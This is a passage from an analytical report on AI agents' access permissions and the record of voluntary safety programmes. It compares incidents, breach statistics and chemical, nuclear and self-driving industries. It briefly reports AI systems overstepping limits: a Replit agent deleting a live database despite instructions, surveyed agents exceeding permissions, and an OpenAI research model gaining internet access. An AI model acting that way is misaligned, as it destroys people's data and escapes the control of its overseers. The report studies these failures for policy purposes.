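| Case | Would approval of each action have helped? | Would narrower access have helped? | Explanation for the broad access | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably, if the user read the request | Yes, the agent could not have reached live data | None beyond the lack of automatic separation | A customer, until the data came back |
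| Amazon | Probably, if the reviewer understood the change | Yes | A misconfigured role, according to Amazon; normal treatment of AI tools, according to employees | Users of one service in one region |
| Salesloft | No, the attackers used the keys directly | Yes, each key would have opened less | The product needed links to customers' systems | At least 700 victims |
| Binance | Unclear, because the attackers held staff credentials | Probably | None in the summaries of its report | Binance, if it keeps its promise |

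Narrower access would probably have helped in all four cases. Approval prompts clearly could have helped in only two, and the experiments on human approval raise some doubt even about those. Lemkin would surely have refused a request that plainly said "delete the live database", but people often miss a harmful action when the prompt shows only a technical command.

The companies have said much less about why the access was so broad. Amazon says someone misconfigured a role. The employees' explanation is closer to convenience, because giving an agent its operator's permissions saves the work of designing separate ones. Amazon could fix one misconfigured role in an afternoon, but if it routinely gave agents their operators' permissions, every team could have the same problem. Replit may have allowed broad access for convenience or because it failed to foresee the danger. Salesloft's product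 needed some access, but that does not explain why attackers could steal so many customers' keys at once.

Competition could have influenced any of these decisions, but nobody has documented that it did. Amazon did not mention a rival in its reply, and neither did Masad in his announcement. This is only weak evidence that rivals played no part, because a company writes a post-mortem for customers, investors and possibly a court, and has little reason to admit that it skipped a safeguard to release a product sooner. Security investigators also try to find out how an intruder got in so that the company can shut the intruder out, and they can do this without asking who granted a permission two years earlier or what deadline that person faced.

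Segal thinks companies could avoid some attacks by easing the pressure for results and thinking about where staff run unfamiliar code. But Segal was giving general advice, had no inside knowledge of how Binance's staff behaved, and sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls.

### After the loss

All four companies tightened controls after the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Amazon did so even though it described the outage as minor. Binance had the strongest financial reason to act because it had promised to pay for the loss. Salesloft's customers bore most of the harm, but the company still had reason to act because they could leave and Salesforce had cut off Salesloft's connection.

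The cases do not show whether the new limits lasted. Companies announced most of these changes within days or weeks of the incident, when customers were paying the most attention. A researcher would have to check the same permissions a year later to find out whether companies had loosened them again.

Replit and Amazon also kept their agents in use. They separated databases or added a reviewer, but neither announced that it would limit its agent to low-risk tasks. Their responses therefore fit the staged reading of the agencies' advice better than the strict one, although they added some of the safeguards only after incidents showed they were needed.

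### IBM's breach studies

A handful of cases cannot show how common missing safeguards are. IBM's annual studies of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts, cover several hundred companies. IBM (2025) announced that 13 per cent of organisations had reported breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The equivalent figure in the 2026 study was 92 per cent (Joos, 2026).

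The 13 per cent is the share that had an AI-related breach among the 600 organisations in the 2025 study, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind, so it does not apply to organisations in general. It comes to about 78 organisations, of which only two or three had proper controls. The 2026 study covered 602 companies. If about as many of them had AI-related incidents, the fall from 97 to 92 per cent amounts to about four companies and could easily be chance.

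IBM's figures suggest that the Salesloft case was not unusual. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that the most common AI-related incidents came through compromised apps, plug-ins or connections to other software. IBM reported that such incidents led to broad loss of data in 60 per cent of cases and disrupted operations in 31 per cent. These figures are not specific to agents, because IBM counted breaches of all AI models and applications, including ordinary chatbots. Joos reports that in 2026 attackers got in through a compromised connection, a linked application or a badly configured cloud service at about one in five affected companies.

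American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's 2025 report as saying that organisations were neglecting security "in favor of do-it-now AI adoption". Haste is a reasonable guess at why controls were missing, but a company might also lack the staff or the software, or might not know that an agent needs controls of its own. Even if haste was the cause, the quotation does not connect it to competitors.

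According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the 2026 study also found that 68 per cent of breached organisations had no policies to oversee AI or to manage staff's unapproved use of it. IBM (2026) adds that fewer than half of organisations were actively securing non-human identities, the accounts and keys that agents and other software use. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* recommends tightly limited permissions that software enforces while an agent is running. This advice is sensible and close to that of the security agencies, but IBM also sells products for managing non-human identities.

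### What the 92 per cent leaves out

IBM's figures cover only companies that had a breach, so we can't tell from them alone whether access controls prevent breaches, though the controls may well do so.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI and 50 of them have an AI-related breach in a year. If 46 of those 50 lacked access controls, then 92 per cent of the breached companies lacked them. To interpret that figure, we need to know how many of all 1,000 companies lacked controls.

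| Companies lacking controls | Breach rate without controls | Companies with controls | Breach rate with controls | What the rates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.2% | 500 | 0.8% | Controls help a great deal |
| 920 | 5% | 80 | 5% | Controls make no difference |
| 980 | 4.7% | 20 | 20% | Companies with controls do worse |

An investigator who looked only at the 50 breached companies would see the same 92 per cent each time.

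A survey by Enterprise Management Associates gives a rough idea of which row is closest to the truth. It found that about two thirds of organisations did not apply least privilege when they set up agents. If 670 of the 1,000 companies lacked controls, their breach rate would be 6.9 per cent, between five and six times the 1.2 per cent rate for the others. That would support the case for controls. But least privilege at setup is a stricter test than having some access controls, and the two studies covered different companies. If the true share without controls were 90 per cent, the difference would almost disappear.

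Even a large difference would not prove that the controls caused it. A company that limits its agents' permissions probably also trains its staff and updates its software, and those habits could explain some of the difference. The comparison could also understate the controls' effect if the companies with the most dangerous uses of AI adopt controls first.

Hindsight may also distort IBM's figures, which concern whether controls were "proper" or "adequate". A manager whose company has just had a breach is likely to say that they weren't, even if a manager at an unbreached company with identical controls might call them adequate. This would raise the percentage of breached companies reporting inadequate controls without any real difference in security.

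The best argument for narrow permissions is that they limit the damage an agent or a thief can do, whatever these statistics show. An agent without access to a live database cannot delete it, even if it ignores instructions, and a stolen key exposes only the records it can open. The Replit and Salesloft cases show this more clearly than a survey could. A breach study would be more useful for measuring how much protection companies get in practice, when staff configure the controls imperfectly and grant exceptions. IBM could do this by comparing companies that had AI-related breaches with similar companies that used AI and had none.

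### The missing denominator

The same difficulty affects any count of incidents. Suppose a group of companies runs 10,000 agents and has 20 serious incidents in a year. The next year it runs 40,000 agents and has 40 serious incidents. Newspapers could accurately report that incidents had doubled, although the risk from each agent had halved. Calculating a rate requires a figure such as the number of agents or the number of actions they took, which incident reports do not include.

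In the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, 28 per cent of users had turned on automatic approval. That figure alone does not show that automatic approval is dangerous, because about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also started with permission checks off. If the users in the reports were similar, automatic approval was hardly more common in the reports than in everyday use. The comparison does not show that automatic approval is safe either, because the two samples cover different products and periods, and some reports may not have mentioned the setting.

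It is unclear whether to count attacks or victims. The Salesloft theft was one attack with at least 700 victims, so the same month could look quiet or disastrous depending on which a database counts.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Lemkin described the Replit deletion to a large audience online. The Kiro outage became public because four people told a newspaper about an unpublished internal Amazon report. Google's investigators warned the public about Drift, and Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion after it suspended withdrawals. A company has no reason to tell anyone if its invoice agent deletes a month of records and it restores them from a backup the same evening. In surveys, more than half of organisations report that an agent has exceeded its permissions, but very few of those events have a public post-mortem.

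Successful limits leave even less evidence. If an agent lacks permission to delete a live database, its attempt produces only an error message in a log. The life insurer in the Financial Stability Board's case study is a rare exception, because it reported what its agents tried to do during tests. A collection of incidents therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which limits were missing or failed. It can't show how many companies confined their agents to low-risk work, or how often doing so prevented a loss.

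To decide how much to spend on limiting its agents, a company needs to know the chance of a breach, which published incidents don't show, as well as the cost. IBM put the average cost of a data breach of any kind at $4.44 million in 2025. Suppose a control would halve the chance of a breach. If a company's chance without the control is one in 50 a year, the control is worth about $44,000 a year. If it is one in 1,000, the control is worth about $2,200 a year, which might not pay for the staff time to maintain it. Companies with the same agents and the same concern for their customers could therefore make opposite decisions, and the published incidents would not show which was right.

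## The record of voluntary safety programmes

Replit, Amazon, Salesloft and Binance all tightened their controls after something went wrong, but too recently for anyone to know whether the new limits will last. The US chemical and nuclear power industries have longer records. Each industry set up a voluntary safety programme after a disaster, and both programmes have run for more than 35 years.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

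In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main US trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and that one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms that follow the security agencies' advice on AI agents have similar freedom, because each decides for itself which tasks are low-risk.

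King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members' plants with other chemical plants. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each company only with its own earlier record, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that the programme had not caused.

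Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members is unfair to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might be persuaded to join by local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change what Dow's Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if Dow takes cleaner techniques from one plant to the other.

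With this correction, members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. The draft covered fewer plants and found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

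The evidence on accidents is different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3 per cent. A second method gives a reduction of 0.66, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

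From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no further fall in accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*), and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no fall in emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

| Study | Plants and years | Comparison | Result |
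|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members against non-members, then each company against its own past | Members improved more slowly, but not significantly so in the second comparison |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Members' plants against statistically similar plants | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Members against non-members, by two methods | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
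| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Change in members' accidents after certification against change at other plants | No significant effect |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Change in members' emissions after certification against change at other plants | No discernible effect |

The programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, possibly because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. None of these studies tests that explanation, but it fits the cost model of agents, in which a firm tries to prevent its own losses and neglects harm to others. If the explanation is right, a voluntary limit on an invoice agent might do more to prevent duplicate payments than to protect suppliers' bank details.

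The programme may also have given weak performers some protection. Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry formed its self-regulatory body, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. That helps careful companies, but it also makes each company less worried about what the others do.

### Nuclear power: inspectors, an insurer and a regulator

In December 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sets standards above the legal minimum and sends teams to inspect its members' plants. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

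About 20 people took part in each inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), many of them on loan from other power companies. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, INPO's president gathered the industry's chief executives privately and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

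The power companies' mutual insurer charged less for plants with top INPO grades, and its board would have considered withdrawing cover from any company that left INPO.

INPO could also rely on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

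These arrangements still exist. In a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO says that every company licensed to run a commercial US reactor is a member and that the insurer receives its inspection reports. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the company has not reported, INPO must make sure the regulator finds out.

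The evidence that INPO works is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, but the regulator's oversight and operators' growing experience may also explain the decline. All the nuclear power companies joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Outsiders also can't check INPO's grades, which it keeps private so that staff will speak frankly.

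The spill commission found cases in which voluntary arrangements failed after the government stepped back. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies wrote a plan to replace federal rules for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

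Nuclear power also provides a test of how competition affects safety. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets, and price-regulated power companies sold about half the country's reactors to independent producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. In a plainer summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

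A reactor in a competitive market earns nothing while it is shut down, so its managers have good reason to avoid incidents. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Competition can therefore improve safety where a failure is expensive for the firm that causes it. But INPO and the regulator were inspecting both groups of reactors, so Hausman's results do not show how competition would have affected safety without those inspections.

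It is not yet clear how far INPO's influence extends to new companies. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. The regulator also planned to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. If INPO's success depended on the regulator, fewer federal inspections could weaken INPO as well as federal oversight.

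An organisation like INPO would be hard to build for AI agents because the companies that use them differ from reactor operators. INPO's 22 members have similar equipment, and they all suffer if one of them has an accident. Reddy explains in a blog post on AI liability that US law strengthens this shared interest by making every reactor operator contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant. Companies that use AI agents rarely share each other's losses in this way.

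### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars as evidence that the market rewards careful firms. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman in Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the staff in each car from two to one. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, but the crash may not have been the main reason, because the unit had also been losing a lot of money.

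In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. There is little sign that passengers had been leaving Cruise for a safer rival before the state and General Motors ended its service.

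Waymo, the careful firm in this comparison, has since had safety problems too. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In November California ordered it off the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after what the company described as encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Days later Waymo issued two safety recalls (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

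Waymo says its cars crash far less often than human drivers. Even if that is true, the cars could still handle closed freeway lanes badly, because the average mostly reflects situations they meet often. The same problem arises when a company expands an AI agent's scope because the agent did well on simpler tasks.

Waymo went further than California's order required. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although California has no power over other states. Waymo may have expected other regulators to follow California, or feared the consequences of a serious crash.

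These three companies show that a public failure can be very expensive for the firm responsible. They provide much less evidence that customers punish carelessness when no regulator is involved. Self-driving firms also need permits, whereas most companies can run an AI agent without one.

### Promises by AI developers

AI developers have also made voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft.

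A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. The scores also don't compare what companies did with what they would have done if they had promised nothing, and that comparison changed the conclusion about Responsible Care.

Anthropic is the clearest case of competition weakening a limit. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is better evidence of motive than most surveys, since someone involved in the decision named competition as a reason. But a company may prefer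 that explanation to admitting that a promise had become inconvenient.

Developers have still paused training since then. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access. The pause shows that a leading company will accept a short delay after its own failure, but it doesn't show how long the company would wait while rivals kept working.

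In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller research projects continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would slow every leading developer, which suggests he doubts that voluntary delays are enough.

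In February Anthropic removed a promise to pause, and in November it delayed its training. A written commitment therefore does not reliably predict what a company will do, since it can be stricter or looser than the company's behaviour.

This is only indirect evidence about firms that use agents. A handful of developers watch each other closely, and outsiders can see when one of them releases a model. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for these developers from aviation and nuclear power, where a small number of expert firms could also organise themselves. Firms that use agents are far more numerous and mostly cannot see what the others are doing. A pause in training also leaves existing agents running with the permissions their owners gave them. Developers have more direct influence through their products' default settings, as when Anthropic made an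 automated check the default in Claude Code.

### What gives the advice force

The security agencies' guidance has no inspectors, grades or penalties, so any pressure to follow it has to come from insurers, regulators, customers and courts.

Insurers have begun by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If an insurer adopts one, its customer has to bear more of the cost of an agent's mistakes, and so has a reason to check more of the agent's work. But an exclusion does not specify which of the agent's permissions to remove, and victims may go unpaid if the customer cannot afford to compensate them.

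An insurance policy with conditions would come closer to the nuclear model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines cover with an audit against its own standard. An insurer could also charge less for an agent that cannot release payments on its own. The lower price would reward a company for limits its customers never see, provided the insurer checks the agent's actual settings. A questionnaire would be less reliable, because the surveys found that many managers were more confident in their agents' permissions than their own practices justified.

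Financial firms face more direct pressure because, although the Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, national regulators can enforce older duties that apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA, for example, requires brokerage firms to supervise their business, and a firm cannot escape that duty by giving the work to an AI agent. These rules rarely mention approval prompts, so a firm has to judge how much human review would satisfy an inspector.

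The EU's AI Act is more specific, requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that only matches invoices would probably fall outside the duty, because the Act defines high risk mainly by threats to people's health, safety and rights, while the security agencies also worry about lost data and damaged systems.

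Contracts can bind companies that no AI law covers. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A company that sells an AI agent to one of these firms may have to show what the agent can access, even if the company itself is not regulated. Large customers can also act without a legal duty, as Salesforce did when it cut off Salesloft's connection after the Drift thefts. A small supplier whose bank details are stored in a large customer's invoice system has much less bargaining power.

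Courts have started to decide who pays for AI agents' mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies will probably find it hard to blame their agents elsewhere too.

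Suppliers may share liability with the firms that use their products. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge ruled in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could face discrimination claims because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Workday had broken the law. If such claims succeed, suppliers will have a reason to build stricter limits into their products, but the firms using them might then feel safer relaxing their own limits.

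Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI models, following the precedent of nuclear power. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The proposal is not law, and because it is aimed at catastrophes, it would do little about smaller errors, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

Research on voluntary programmes suggests that, of these pressures, outside coercion and clear, impartial checks of compliance will matter most. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on both. The results on certification suggest that checks alone may not be enough. A bank's agents may now face both coercion and checks, while an agent in an ordinary manufacturer's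 accounts department may face neither until something goes wrong.

### Whether limits weaken as agents improve

Several of these pressures could grow, but agents will also become more capable. A common argument is that this will weaken voluntary limits, because firms will gain more from autonomy, find review harder, see rivals loosen their limits, and bear only part of the harm.

The gain from letting agents work without approval probably rises as they get faster. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a job and then waits 10 minutes for a person to approve the result. The wait is a seventh of the total time. If a better agent does the job in five minutes, the wait is two thirds of the total. The company still loses only 10 minutes, but approval now limits how fast the work gets done. This happens even without competitors, though the delay is a greater disadvantage if a competitor has stopped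 waiting for approval.

Review also gets harder if agents produce more work than people can read, or work that people no longer understand. The experiments and interviews give this some support: people skimmed long outputs and trusted agents most in areas they knew least. But AI tools can also make review cheaper, in which case the cost model predicts more review.

The argument's weakest assumption is that firms can see what their rivals do. Players in the race experiment could see all of a rival's moves, but a company may not know whether a rival is faster because of looser limits or better software. This uncertainty may not stop firms from loosening their own limits, because a manager who merely believes that everyone else has turned off approval prompts has the same reason to turn them off as one who knows it. A careful rival has no easy way to prove that belief wrong.

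Some harm falls on people outside the firm, and the record of Responsible Care suggests that voluntary programmes are weakest in those cases. More capable agents could increase this harm because firms will connect them to more systems and more people's data. Liability and insurance can shift the cost back to the firm, so this part of the argument depends on law as much as on technology.

Even if firms relax their limits, they may not become less safe. Suppose an agent makes one error in 100 actions and human reviewers catch half of the errors, so one action in 200 goes wrong. A better agent that makes one error in 1,000 actions would go wrong a fifth as often, even without review. Automated checks could make it safer still. A company that kept its old approval prompts for the better agent would spend money to catch very few errors.

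But the total harm can still rise. If the company uses the better agent for ten times as many actions, about twice as many go wrong, and some of the new actions may be more serious than the old ones. In aviation, reliability improved faster than use grew. According to the spill commission, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines operated at least ten times as many flights. The airlines had a strong regulator and a public that could refuse to fly.

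Serious accidents can also lead organisations to restore limits. Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and INPO followed Three Mile Island. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy set up a new safety system in 54 days, and it had lost no submarine certified under that system by the time of the commission's report. But the Navy does not compete for customers and can order its staff to comply. In each case, the improvement also came only after the disaster had harmed people.

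This kind of correction could become less frequent if agents become more reliable. The spill commission warned that companies grow complacent when years pass without a major accident. An invoice company whose agent has made no serious mistake for two years will find it hard to justify paying a clerk to look for one, even if the agent can now do far more damage than when it started. INPO deals with this problem by regularly inspecting plants that have had no accident, but most companies that use AI agents have no equivalent inspector.
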